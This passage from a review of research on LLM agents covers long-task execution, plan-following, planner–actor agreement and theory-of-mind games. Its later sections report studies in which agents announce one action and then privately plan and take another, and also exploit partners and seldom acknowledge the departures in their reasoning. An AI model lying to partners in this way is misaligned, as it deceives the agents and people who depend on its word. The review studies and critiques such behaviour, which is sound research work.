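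*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested execution alone by giving the model both the plan and the knowledge it needed. The model had a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. At each turn it received a word, looked up its number and added that to a running total. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but when it had to answer without reasoning first, the chance that it had made no mistakes fell below half within 15 turns. This corresponds to an accuracy of about 95% per turn.

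Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers to make a chosen share of them wrong. The more errors the history contained, the worse the model did at turn 100. Larger models also showed this effect, which the researchers call self-conditioning, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not. Reasoning also let models complete far longer tasks in a single turn. With at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120.

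Later studies confirm that length is a problem but disagree about how serious it is. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, gave 15 models arithmetic procedures to follow exactly. Average accuracy fell from 63% with 5 steps to 20% with 95 steps, often because the models answered too early or not at all. They almost never corrected a wrong first answer.

Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard digital fingerprint of a text, through 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier ones. On one provider's servers, 21 of the 34 runs that produced a fingerprint (62%) got it right, whereas 99% accuracy per step would predict 14%. Another 71 runs, including some abandoned during development, produced no fingerprint. Success collapsed when the software running the model stopped giving it its own earlier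 reasoning. The same model can seem able or unable to carry out a long plan depending on that software.

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a ledger of 400 records and had it number each one. The model made no numbering errors in 20 runs, but it lost count in all 20 when Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record. In a separate test, Serval secretly added 10 to the model's count partway through, and the model continued from the wrong number every time. With a reminder of the true count before each record, it returned to the right number within two steps. Messages from a partner are also extra text, so an agent in a team might lose its place just because it has more to read.

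Researchers who find a wrong action should also check what came before it. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) sorted 6,967 mistakes by agents on long tasks. Action and execution mistakes made up 45.1% of the total, but only 35% of the mistakes in this category were original errors. The rest followed from something that had already gone wrong.

### Whether agents follow plans

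In a real task the agent can usually depart from its plan. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) studied 21,120 runs in which coding agents tried to fix reported bugs. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch it and check the patch. GPT-5 mini usually skipped writing the test, and DeepSeek-V3 often left out steps or changed their order. Agents that followed the plan more closely fixed more bugs. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced violations and improved results, which suggests that some agents were losing track of the plan. Agents given a poor plan did worse than agents given no plan.

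In that study, the developers supplied the plan. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026), the agent chose one of four ways of planning and wrote its own plan.

- *Predefined:* write all the steps in advance and don't revise them.
- *Sequential:* take one step at a time and update the rest.
- *Hierarchical:* divide the task into subgoals and delegate them.
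- *Search:* try several plans and keep the best result.

The agent then worked as usual, with the plan in its prompt but nothing enforcing it. A program checked whether the agent had carried out every step in the declared order, allowing extra actions in between.

Agents kept to the declared order in 22–45% of runs on household tasks in a text game (ALFWorld) and web tasks (Mind2Web), 12–25% on bug fixing (SWE-bench), and 42–68% on a second set of web tasks (WebArena). They kept to longer plans less often. In ALFWorld, Gemma-4-26B kept to 50% of plans with four or five steps but only 5% of those with six or seven. A constant error rate per step would predict about 36% for the longer plans, so the extra steps alone can't explain the drop. DeepSeek-V4's rate fell from 37% to 21%, which the extra steps can explain because a constant error rate predicts 24%.

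These percentages are rough. The program's verdicts agreed only modestly with those of two human judges (kappa of 0.31 and 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the judges agreed with each other only slightly more (0.35). An agent may also have good reason to abandon a plan when it learns something new.

To test whether following the plan helps, the researchers built a separate program to force the agent to follow each planning method. The table shows how often DeepSeek-V4 completed its tasks.

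| | No plan | Plan in prompt | Program for the agent's chosen way | Program for the best single way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44% | 48% | 72% | 92% (search) |
| SWE-bench | 38% | 36% | 42% | 44% (hierarchical) |
| WebArena | 46% | 47% | 46% | 58% (search) |

Oota and colleagues emphasise the rise in ALFWorld success from 48% to 92%, but they picked the best way of planning after seeing the results, and search gets several attempts at each task. Enforcing the agent's own choice raised the success rate from 48% to 72%, still a large gain, but did not improve it on WebArena. In ALFWorld, a model's ratings of plan quality barely correlated with success (0.18 at most), so an evaluator who reads only the plan learns little about how the run will end.

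### One model as planner and actor

Developers often split an agent into a planner, which sets subgoals, and an actor, which carries them out. This is the simplest case of one agent relying on another's words, because the two share a goal and may be the same model. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied such pairs in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. At each handover from planner to actor, both reported the relevant facts about the same screen in a fixed format, without seeing each other's reports. A program then checked the reports for contradictions.

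The planner and actor disagreed about the facts at least once in 85.0% of the analysed failed runs. The actor failed to pursue its subgoal in 31.1%, and 8.4% showed a lack of planning or execution ability. Disagreement was so common that it would appear in most long runs whatever their outcome, so the 85.0% figure does not establish that disagreement caused the failures. With Claude Opus 5 in both roles, planner and actor disagreed at 26.5% of handovers. If disagreements were independent across handovers, 84% of runs with six handovers would contain at least one. Even among runs in which the actor pursued every subgoal, 82.9% contained a disagreement.

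Changing what the agents know provides better evidence. With GPT-5.6-sol as planner and the related GPT-5.6-terra as actor, supplying the true facts cut disagreement from 61.9% to 7.3% of handovers and raised success from 47.2% to 84.1%. Some of that gain must come from each agent seeing the board correctly, so agreement between the agents explains only part of it. In a second intervention, the researchers supplied no facts but told the pair where their reports conflicted so that they could discuss it. Success in MiniGrid rose from 38.6% to 54.4%.

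Much of the disagreement came from misreading images. When the agents received the board as text, the disagreement rate fell from 26.5% to 9.6% for Opus 5 and from 41.6% to 2.5% for GPT-5.6-sol. Random variation between answers explains only a small part of the rest, since with images Opus 5's answers disagreed across roles 22.8 percentage points more often than within one role.

An agent's misreading of its situation can look like poor teamwork. When a subgoal was impossible, GPT-5.6-sol as actor handed it back to the planner only 0.4% of the time. When it was given the relevant facts about the board, it did so 94.5% of the time. Without those facts, the actor had not noticed the problem, but someone reading the log would have seen only that it didn't tell the planner.

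### What to subtract before blaming cooperation

Single agents, then, leave their own conclusions and plans unexecuted quite often. Before calling a failure in a team a failure of cooperation, a researcher has to know how often the same agent would have failed at its part alone:

failure due to the partner = rate of right actions alone − rate of right actions with a partner

In the shared settings file example, suppose agent A edits the agreed half in 60 of 100 joint episodes. The researcher then runs A alone. A writes a private plan for which half to edit, and the researcher replays B's recorded edits from the joint episodes as ordinary file updates. If A keeps to its plan in 75 of 100 solo episodes, 25 of its 40 joint failures would have happened even without B. Only the other 15 could be due to B's presence.

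The comparison is only fair if the solo agent has the same model, scaffold, number of steps and information. It should also have as much text to read, given how easily irrelevant text made Qwen3-8B lose count. Some coding benchmarks have one agent do both partners' work as a baseline, but this measures something different because that agent has twice as much to do and doesn't need to divide the work.

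Even a careful subtraction has limits. A recording can't react to A, so it becomes unrealistic once A does something that would have changed B's next edit. The result is also a net figure, so if B's messages turn 10 failures into successes and 25 successes into failures, the difference is again 15. The remaining failures may be unrelated to A's willingness to cooperate, since B's presence could also have made A lose track of the file.

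The solo rate has to be measured on the same task as the pair's, because rates differ widely between tasks. DeepSeek-V4 kept to its declared plans in 68% of runs on WebArena and 25% on SWE-bench. A researcher who used the WebArena rate as the baseline for a pair of coding agents would attribute to the partnership failures that each agent would have produced alone.

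## Games that compare predicting a partner with responding to one

When an agent works with a partner, its best action depends on what the partner is about to do. Simple repeated games isolate this dependence. Researchers program the partner to follow a fixed strategy and run the game long enough for the agent to see the pattern. They can then ask the agent what the partner will do next and compare the answer with the agent's own move.

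### Prediction error and regret

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) introduced the distinction between literal and functional theory of mind in *Position*. They argue that most theory-of-mind tests for LLMs measure only how well a model describes or predicts other people. Psychologists can usually assume that a person who makes a good prediction will also use it, but it isn't safe to assume this of an LLM.

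For literal theory of mind, they define a loss over *T* rounds:

literal loss = *D*(φ(*a*₁, …, *a*ₜ), φ(*p*₁, …, *p*ₜ)), with *t* = *T*

Here the *a*'s are the partner's actions and the *p*'s are the agent's predictions of them. The function φ converts actions into whatever the researcher wants to study, such as goals or beliefs, and *D* measures how far apart the two results are. In their games, φ leaves the actions unchanged and *D* is the percentage of wrong predictions.

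For functional theory of mind, they use regret:

regret = Σ (*b*ₜ − *r*ₜ), summed over all rounds

where *r*ₜ is the agent's reward in round *t* and *b*ₜ is what the best policy against that partner would have earned. Predictions do not appear in this formula. An agent that finds the winning move by trial and error can have low regret without being able to say what its partner will do.

To measure prediction and response on the same scale, Riemer and colleagues also calculate the regret of a hypothetical player that always plays the best reply to the LLM's predictions. If the LLM's own regret is higher, it would have done better by acting on its predictions.

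### A partner who always plays Rock

In the rock-paper-scissors game, a win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The partner picks one move and repeats it for 100 rounds. If that move is Rock, an agent that always plays Paper earns a point every round. An agent that plays all three moves equally often earns nothing on average, so its regret, the gap between its score and the best possible score, is 1 point per round. Game theorists recommend this even mixture against an opponent who might exploit any pattern, but after fifty straight rounds of Rock, the agent has good reason to expect Rock again and play Paper.

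Wrong predictions also lead to regret. If the partner plays Rock, an agent that expects Paper plays Scissors and loses, for a regret of 2, while one that expects Scissors plays Rock and ties, for a regret of 1. If the two errors are equally common, the average regret per error is 1.5. Llama-2 70B predicted its partner's move correctly 96.8% of the time, so acting on its predictions would have given it an average regret of 1.5 × 0.032 = 0.048 per round. Its actual regret was 0.971, about the same as choosing at random.

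| | Correct predictions | Regret if it had followed them | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.119 | 0.857 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |

The program in the top row starts with no knowledge of the payoffs or the partner, and learns both from play.

The table is weaker evidence of what the models "knew" than it appears. Riemer and colleagues got these predictions by comparing the probabilities that the model gave to each move as the next word after the game history. When that history is full of "Rock", a text predictor will favour "Rock" whether or not it represents a player. When they instead asked Mixtral for the prediction as a question, its accuracy fell from 96.7% to 59.6%. When they had it reason first, accuracy fell to 33.5%, about the same as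 guessing.

With reasoning, Mixtral played better than it would have by following its own predictions, with a regret of 0.648 rather than 0.998. So the size and even the direction of the gap between prediction and play depend on how the researcher asks for the prediction.

### GPT-4 and the alternating partner

Rock-paper-scissors is purely competitive. The Battle of the Sexes is closer to cooperation, and resembles two coding agents that both want a working merge but each prefer their own version of a disputed line. In the traditional story, a couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, used these payoffs, with GPT-4's points first:

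| | Partner: football | Partner: ballet |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: football | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| GPT-4: ballet | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

People who play this game repeatedly often settle into taking turns. The researchers therefore programmed a partner to alternate for ten rounds, starting with football, GPT-4's preferred option. GPT-4 chose football every time, so it coordinated with its partner in only five rounds and earned 50 points instead of the 85 it would have earned by taking turns.

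Changing the option labels, their order, the units of reward or the cover story made no difference. When the researchers gradually changed the payoffs until GPT-4 preferred the other option, it switched to playing that option every round.

They then asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's next move, and it predicted the alternation correctly from round 5. When it saw the same history as an observer of a game between two other players, it did so from round 3. They conclude that GPT-4 could apparently predict the alternation but did not act on its prediction.

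The same researchers also tested the Prisoner's Dilemma, where better knowledge of a partner need not lead to cooperation. Mutual cooperation paid 8 points each and mutual defection 5, while a lone defector got 10 and its partner nothing. GPT-4 never cooperated again after its partner defected once. When the researchers told it in advance that the partner would defect once and cooperate from then on, GPT-4 defected in every round. It used what it knew to exploit its partner and maximise its own score, so this result is a poor example of a knowing–doing gap.

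Telling GPT-4 that the other player sometimes makes mistakes did restore cooperation. In the 2023 preprint by Akata, Schulz and colleagues, the model resumed cooperating in round 3.

### Asking for the prediction before the move

If GPT-4 could predict the alternation, asking it to predict its partner's move before choosing its own might help it alternate too. Akata and colleagues call this prompting method social chain-of-thought. With it, GPT-4 began alternating in round 5 (round 6 in the preprint). Assuming GPT-4 played football in the first four rounds, its score would rise from 50 to 71.

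The effect carried over to human partners in an experiment with 195 people. In the Battle of the Sexes, participants coordinated more often and scored higher when GPT-4 had to predict their move before choosing its own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation rose slightly, but participants' scores did not detectably change.

Van Duijn and colleagues list three possible explanations for the gap between literal and functional theory of mind: the model lacks the ability, it has the ability but does not use it unprompted, or it represents the partner's beliefs but nothing connects them to its choice of action. They interpret the success of social chain-of-thought as support for the second explanation, which suggests that the prompt got GPT-4 to use knowledge it already had. A model may apply this ability only when the context looks like a theory-of-mind problem.

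But the new prompt also changed other things. It gave GPT-4 room to work things out in writing, whereas the original games required an answer of a single token (a word or part of one). It also implied that the partner's move mattered, which might have shifted GPT-4 from picking its favourite option to trying to match its partner. Finally, it put the name of an option into the text just before the choice. In the Battle of the Sexes, the best reply to "ballet" is "ballet", so a model that repeated the last option named would appear to be responding to its partner.

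Riemer and colleagues provide some of the missing comparisons, although with different models. The table shows Mixtral's regret per round against partners that always make the same move. Random play would give a regret of 1 in rock-paper-scissors and about 4.25 in the Battle of the Sexes.

| | Plain question | Reasoning first | Prediction first | If it had followed those predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
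| Rock-paper-scissors | 0.881 | 0.648 | 0.643 | 0.119 |
| Battle of the Sexes | 2.518 | 2.169 | 2.082 | 0.182 |

For Mixtral, predicting first did better than the plain question but no better than ordinary reasoning, so extra thinking could account for the whole benefit. Most of the regret remained, even though the predictions were right at least 92% of the time and were in the prompt when Mixtral chose.

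The researchers also told Llama-3 70B its partner's actual next move. In the Battle of the Sexes, repeating that move would have given it zero regret, but its regret was 1.343 per round. This model was therefore not simply copying the move, though GPT-4 may have been. In rock-paper-scissors, its regret was 0.238, slightly worse than the 0.213 it achieved by reasoning without the information.

One variant removed the game history but gave Llama-3 the payoffs, the partner's next move and an instruction to maximise its reward. Its regret in rock-paper-scissors was 1.275, worse than random play. When the researchers removed the payoffs and kept the history, regret fell to 0.103. Llama-3 could evidently identify the winning move from the history, but could not reliably work out from the payoffs that Paper beats Rock. Better prediction would not fix this, because Llama-3 already had the partner's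 next move. The failure lies in finding the best reply to that move, so it is closer to a missing skill than to unused knowledge.

Riemer and colleagues also tested the Prisoner's Dilemma, but those results are hard to interpret. Defection is the best reply to either move in a standard one-round dilemma, so mistaken predictions about a partner that never changes its move should not lower the payoff. They nevertheless report losses of up to 1.342 per round from following Mixtral's predictions, so either their payoffs or their imaginary player must differ from the textbook case. Regret is also an odd measure of cooperation in this game, because cooperating with a partner who always cooperates counts as a mistake. With Akata and colleagues' payoffs, it earns 2 points less per round than defecting.

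Researchers could test more directly whether predictions guide an agent's moves by writing the prediction themselves, sometimes making it false, and checking whether the agent still plays the best reply to it.

### Reasoning models

The models above are all old, and newer ones that reason at length before answering do much better against simple partners. Riemer and colleagues tested an early reasoning model, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. They paired it with partners that never changed their move and with tit-for-tat partners, whose moves depend on the agent's earlier moves.

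| | Correct predictions | Regret if it had followed them | Actual regret | Simple program's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors, fixed move | 63.7% | 0.544 | 0.074 | 0.083 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, tit-for-tat | 38.6% | 0.921 | 0.906 | 0.224 |
| Battle of the Sexes, fixed move | 97.2% | 0.233 | 0.126 | 0.211 |
| Battle of the Sexes, tit-for-tat | 94.5% | 0.466 | 0.045 | 0.468 |

In three of the four cases, the model beat the simple program and also did better than its own predictions would have allowed. An evaluator who looked only at its predictions in rock-paper-scissors would have underrated it badly. The exception is tit-for-tat in rock-paper-scissors, where it played almost as badly as at random. There, however, its predictions were barely better than chance, so it had little knowledge to act on. (It also did poorly with tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma despite predicting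 88.9% of moves, but the doubts about that game apply here too.)

Frontier models can exploit more complicated patterns. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) had four models play 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 programmed opponents, and compared them with 411 people who had faced the same opponents. Against opponents with fixed rules, such as playing whatever beats their rival's last move, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people and approached the best possible win rate sooner. GPT OSS 120B, a smaller open-weight model, got worse as the game went on. Neither people nor models beat the most complex fixed rule.

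Wang and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study in which GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 did no better than random and GPT-4 remained below human level. They did not ask their models for predictions, so they did not directly measure the gap between predicting and responding. But a model that scores close to the best possible can rarely be failing to act on what it knows. The failure against a partner who always plays Rock therefore seems to be a weakness of older models rather than a lasting property of LLMs.

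*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares models' stated beliefs about opponents with their moves and finds that models often fail to choose the best action even when their beliefs are good. Models also tend to favour actions labelled with particular letters. The gap between beliefs and actions is narrower in frontier models. For GPT-5.4 mini, it largely closes in games with two actions but reopens in games with three. Prompts that put the model's beliefs into words did not consistently raise its payoffs, which is further evidence that predicting first is not a general remedy.

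Agents may have trouble with tit-for-tat because they fail to recognise it. Until an agent defects, tit-for-tat looks exactly like a partner who always cooperates. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) reports that a correct belief about the opponent was associated with the best action in most games. The model ended up with the wrong belief in almost half of the rounds against tit-for-tat, but it learned to cooperate in return when its belief was correct. This is only an association, but it suggests that a reasoning model often chooses a bad move because it has misjudged its partner.

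### Private information and limited messages

Some newer benchmarks call a task "functional" even though the model doesn't act in it. *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on real counselling, support and persuasion dialogues. Most could identify a speaker's beliefs, intentions or emotions from the conversation, many with over 90% accuracy. The "functional" task then gave them a description of the speaker's mental state, without the conversation, and asked them to choose among four possible continuations. Most models scored below or near the 25% expected from guessing, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 80–87%.

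Choosing a continuation is still a prediction, so a low score is little evidence of whether a model would act on what it knows. GPT-4.1 scored only 6–13%, well below chance, which means it systematically favored the wrong options. Yadav and colleagues had designed those options to resemble the right answer, and replacing them with unrelated ones raised scores by 44 to 83 points. The results do show that a model can name someone's mental state and still fail to predict what follows from it, a weakness that would come before any gap between prediction and action.

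*EnactToM*, by contrast, requires agents to act. Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) placed teams of agents in a simulated house, where each could enter only some rooms, held private information and could send only a few messages. A team succeeded if it put the house into the required state. Afterwards, the researchers asked each agent what another agent knew, such as whether that agent thought the fridge was open. They kept only tasks that agents could complete when everyone had all the information, so a lack of household skills should explain few of the failures.

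In single attempts on the hard set, the seven models completed 5.2% of the tasks but answered an average of 45.0% of the belief tests correctly. No model completed any task in all three attempts.

On the standard set, there was almost no gap on average, with the models completing 18.7% of tasks and passing 19.1% of belief tests. However, Gemini Flash did better on the tasks (42.5% against 27.5%), while o3 did better on the belief tests (34.2% against 12.5%).

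The way Juneja and colleagues built the hard set may explain part of this difference. An AI agent wrote new tasks after seeing example tasks. Current models had failed to complete 90% of the examples used for the hard set, compared with 80% for the standard set. This method favored tasks that models fail to complete, but it did not select for wrong answers about beliefs. The hard set is therefore good evidence that such gaps exist, but not a reliable measure of how common they are.

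The failures do involve partners. Of 40 checked by hand, 37 concerned which agent knew what. In one task, only one agent knew which table to use. It first messaged a partner it could not reach, then sent an irrelevant fact to the partner it could reach.

The belief questions came at the end of each episode, after the agent had seen more messages and the results of its actions. A correct answer therefore does not establish that the agent knew the same thing when it had to decide whom to message. To show that the agent ignored its own knowledge, a researcher would have to ask the question just before the agent sent its message, and also run the task without the question to check that asking did not change what the agent did.

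## Games in which agents announce an action and then choose

In the games described so far, an agent had to infer its partner's next move from earlier ones. In most shared work, partners can tell each other what they are going to do. Each agent then has to decide whether to believe its partner's announcement and whether to keep to its own.

### When cheap talk deserves belief

Cheap talk binds no one, and whether a listener should believe it depends on what the speaker stands to gain. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a sender who knows something that a receiver doesn't. The closer their interests, the more the sender's messages can reveal. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) notes in its review of the theory that talk can also be empty. In what game theorists call babbling, listeners ignore every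 message, so speakers have no reason to make their messages meaningful.

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) discusses two conditions for believing an announced action. An announcement is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker would want the listener to believe it only when it is true.

When two agents score only if their merged settings file works, the announcement "I will edit the bottom half" meets both conditions. In the dilemma version, the announcement "I will check my edit" meets neither. If the partner believes the announcement and checks, the agent that made it scores 4 points by skipping its own check and only 3 by doing it. An agent that plans to skip also still wants its partner to check.

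In a stag hunt, a promise can be self-committing and still uninformative. Suppose the agents get 3 points each if both check and 2 each if both skip, while a lone checker gets 1 and a lone skipper 2.5. A promise to check is self-committing because an agent that expects its partner to check gets 3 by checking too and only 2.5 by skipping. But an agent that distrusts its partner and means to skip also gains if the partner checks, since it gets 2.5 instead of 2. It would therefore make the same promise, so the partner learns nothing from hearing it. Aumann (1990) made this argument in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing*. Farrell and Rabin accepted its force but suspected that talk would help in practice.

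The public goods game is a dilemma for larger groups. Five players have 5 tokens each and decide how many to put into a pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by 1.5 and splits it equally, so a player who gives *a* tokens earns

payoff = 5 − *a* + 1.5 × (total given) / 5

A player loses 1 for each token given and gets back 0.3. If all five players promise 5 tokens and keep their word, each earns 1.5 × 25 / 5 = 7.5. If one player secretly gives nothing while the others keep their word, that player earns 5 + 1.5 × 20 / 5 = 11 and the others earn 6 each. If nobody gives anything, everyone earns 5. A listener who knows these payoffs has no reason to believe a promise to give.

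### Announcements assigned by researchers

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on the public goods game and five other games, with three to five players.

| Game | Choice | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | Cheap or expensive dish | The expensive dish is worth more to the eater, but everyone splits the bill |
| El Farol bar | Go or stay home | Going pays 10 if fewer than half go and −5 otherwise; staying pays 0 |
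| Volunteer's dilemma | Volunteer or not | A volunteer gets 0 and a free-rider 1; with no volunteer, everyone gets −5 |
| Commons | Catch 0–5 fish | Players keep their catch, unless the total exceeds three fish per player and everyone gets 0 |
| Weakest link | Effort of 0–5 | 3 × the group's lowest effort − 2 × one's own |

Each scenario involved only one model. The researchers gave it the rules, an announcement it had supposedly made and a summary of the other players' announcements, then asked what it would actually do. They covered every strategically distinct combination and took the most common of five answers for each. On average, the models departed from their announcement in 56.6% of scenarios. The rate ranged from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

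These can hardly be called broken promises, because the researchers assigned the announcements and the models did not choose them. The prompt also told the model, "Your goal is to maximize your final payout", and did not ask it to keep its word. In the public goods game, a model maximizes its payout by giving nothing, whatever the announcement.

The 56.6% is also less striking when compared with the 67% average expected from an agent that ignores its own announcement. The scenarios gave the model each possible announcement equally often, so such an agent would depart from it half the time in the three games with two options and five times in six in the three games with six options. GPT-5 mini departed from its announcement 66.7% of the time at every group size, which matches this baseline. Most of the other models did so less often, so the announcement influenced them somewhat even though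 it had no effect on their payoffs.

Shi and colleagues sorted the departures by who would gain if the other players kept their word. The last column shows how often models made each kind of departure when the game allowed it.

| Class | Agent | Group | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Gains | No worse off | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Gains | Worse off | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | Doesn't gain | Better off | 27.7% |
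| Sabotaging | Doesn't gain | No better off | 19.3% |

Departing from an announced action can be the right thing to do, as in one commons scenario where three players can safely catch 9 fish in total. The model has "announced" 2 and the others 4 each, 10 in total, so if everyone keeps their word, they all get nothing. If the model catches 1 instead, it saves the stock and still gets a fish, which is a win-win departure. Catching none also saves the stock but leaves the model with nothing, which is an altruistic departure.

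The win-win label can be too generous, however. In the volunteer's dilemma, the researchers count the group as well off if anyone volunteers. So if an agent announces that it will volunteer, then leaves the job to another agent that announced the same, the broken promise counts as win-win, though most people would call it free-riding.

GPT-5.1 then read the reasoning behind 20,428 departures and scored how far it acknowledged the departure.

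| Score | Reasoning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Doesn't mention the announcement | 49.6% |
| 2 | Mentions it only as a fact | 4.3% |
| 3 | Acknowledges the change in neutral words | 29.8% |
| 4 | Uses words such as "lie" or "break promise" | 4.7% |
| 5 | Reasons strategically, for example about privacy or others deviating | 11.5% |

When GPT-5 mini departed from its announced action, its reasoning did not mention the announcement in 83% of cases, compared with 19% for Qwen3-235B. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main failure is unreflective pursuit of payoff, not deliberate deception.

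The scores are weak evidence about what the models took into account. The prompt asked for "brief reasoning", and a short explanation can easily leave out an announcement that the model never made and that doesn't affect its payoff. An agent can also score 5 with general game-theoretic reasoning, without acknowledging that it departed from the announced action. In one published example, Qwen3-30B's reasoning supports catching no fish, as announced, but its recorded catch is five. The recorded action is the most common of five answers, so the reasoning may come from a different answer.

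### Announcements the agents write themselves

In a second study, agents made their own announcements. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five agents play the same six games for ten rounds. Each round had three steps:

1. Each agent privately writes down the action it intends to take and what it will announce.
2. The agents announce in turn, each seeing the earlier announcements.
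3. Each agent sees all the announcements, along with its own plan, and privately chooses.

Afterwards, the agents saw what everyone had done and rated their trust in each other from 1 to 5. The prompts again told them to maximise their own payout. The researchers called a broken announcement premeditated if the agent's private plan had named a different action. The table gives the share of announcements that agents broke in groups running a single model and, in brackets, the share of those broken announcements that were premeditated.

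| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | 97% (100%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (100%) |
| El Farol bar | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 29% (4%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
| Commons | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
| Public goods | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
| Weakest link | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |

No model was consistently reliable or unreliable. In seven of the 17 combinations with any broken announcements, more than 90% of the breaks were premeditated. In the volunteer's dilemma, however, GPT-5.2 almost always planned and announced the same action, then changed its choice at the last step. This change could be a reasonable response to the other agents' announcements.

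The results partly fit the theory. In the weakest-link game, a promise of full effort is self-committing because, if everyone else gives 5, an agent earns 5 by giving 5 and only 4 by giving 4. GPT-5.2 and Claude broke the fewest announcements there, and Claude's groups earned the maximum in every round. But agents can keep their word and still coordinate badly. GPT-5.2 kept about 85% of its announcements but averaged only 0.62, so its groups must have put in low or uneven effort.

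Agents can also become more honest without becoming more cooperative. In the first round of the diner's dilemma, every Claude agent broke its announcement, but only 6% did so in the second. The agents had changed their announcements to match their orders, and their payoffs stayed at the level reached when everyone orders the expensive dish. In the public goods game, Claude's broken announcements also fell, from 100% in the first round to 8% in the last, but average payoffs rose from 5.00 to 6.07, so its actions became more cooperative too.

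In their first study, Shi and colleagues argued that models that break assigned announcements would probably break their own. The first round of the public goods game supports this, since models broke 89–100% of announcements, but the weakest-link game doesn't, at least for Claude. In that game, keeping an assigned announcement often makes no sense. For example, an agent assigned an announcement of effort 5 when another agent has announced 1 would earn 3 − 10 = −7 by keeping to it, but 3 − 2 = 1 by dropping to 1.

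### Llama's broken word and cooperative act

With five diners, everyone earns 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one. If only one diner orders the expensive dish, that diner earns 6.8 and the others earn 1.8 each. GPT-5.2 and Llama agents broke almost the same share of their announcements in this game. GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one and earned 2.00 each, while Llama agents announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one and earned 2.99.

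GPT-5.2 therefore announced the right action but took the wrong one, while Llama did the reverse. Both would get the same score on a measure that counts only mismatches between announcement and action.

Shi and colleagues do not establish why Llama did this. The agents' private plans already named the cheap dish, so they did not change their minds at the last minute. The mismatch between announcement and choice did affect how the agents rated one another. Llama agents gave each other an average trust score of 1.07, on a scale where 1 means "will definitely defect/lie", although their partners had cooperated in nearly every round. In the bar game, the agents showed the same kind of mismatch, announcing that they would go and then staying home. They earned 0.01 on average, when two of the five could have gone and earned 10 each.

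Llama earned less than the other models when it played with them. A single Llama agent that announced first earned 0.82 per round in a group with four GPT-5.2 agents, who earned 2.37. With four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62. Because everyone pays the same share of the bill, we can infer from the payoffs how often each model ordered the expensive dish. GPT-5.2 and Claude must have ordered it almost every time, and Llama must have ordered it in about 69% of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 48% with Claude.

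Shi and colleagues argue that the models follow different conventions, with Llama treating announcements as commitments and adjusting to them, while the other two treat them as cheap talk. As evidence, they note that Llama did even worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else. But in all-Llama groups, the agents heard their partners announce the expensive dish and still ordered the cheap one, which they would not do if they took announcements as binding. In the mixed groups, a single Llama agent's choice matched the majority's announcements only 52–59% of the time, slightly above chance. Llama may simply tend to order the cheap dish, which other models can exploit.

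The result is reversed when two Llama agents play with three GPT-5.2 agents, with Llama earning 2.85 more than GPT-5.2. By the same arithmetic, GPT-5.2 would have had to order the cheap dish about 90% of the time, which is very different from how it played elsewhere, so this result needs checking.

Claude and GPT-5.2 did not exploit each other. In the first round of their mixed groups, about 90% of agents falsely announced that they would choose the cheap dish. By the fourth round, they were truthfully announcing the expensive one. Trust scores rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 over these rounds, but payoffs stayed at 2.00. An evaluator who relied on the trust scores would wrongly conclude that the agents had begun to cooperate.

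### How unacknowledged departures can also be planned

The first study found that models mostly broke their announcements without acknowledging it, while the second found that they often planned to break them. This difference comes largely from how each study collected its text.

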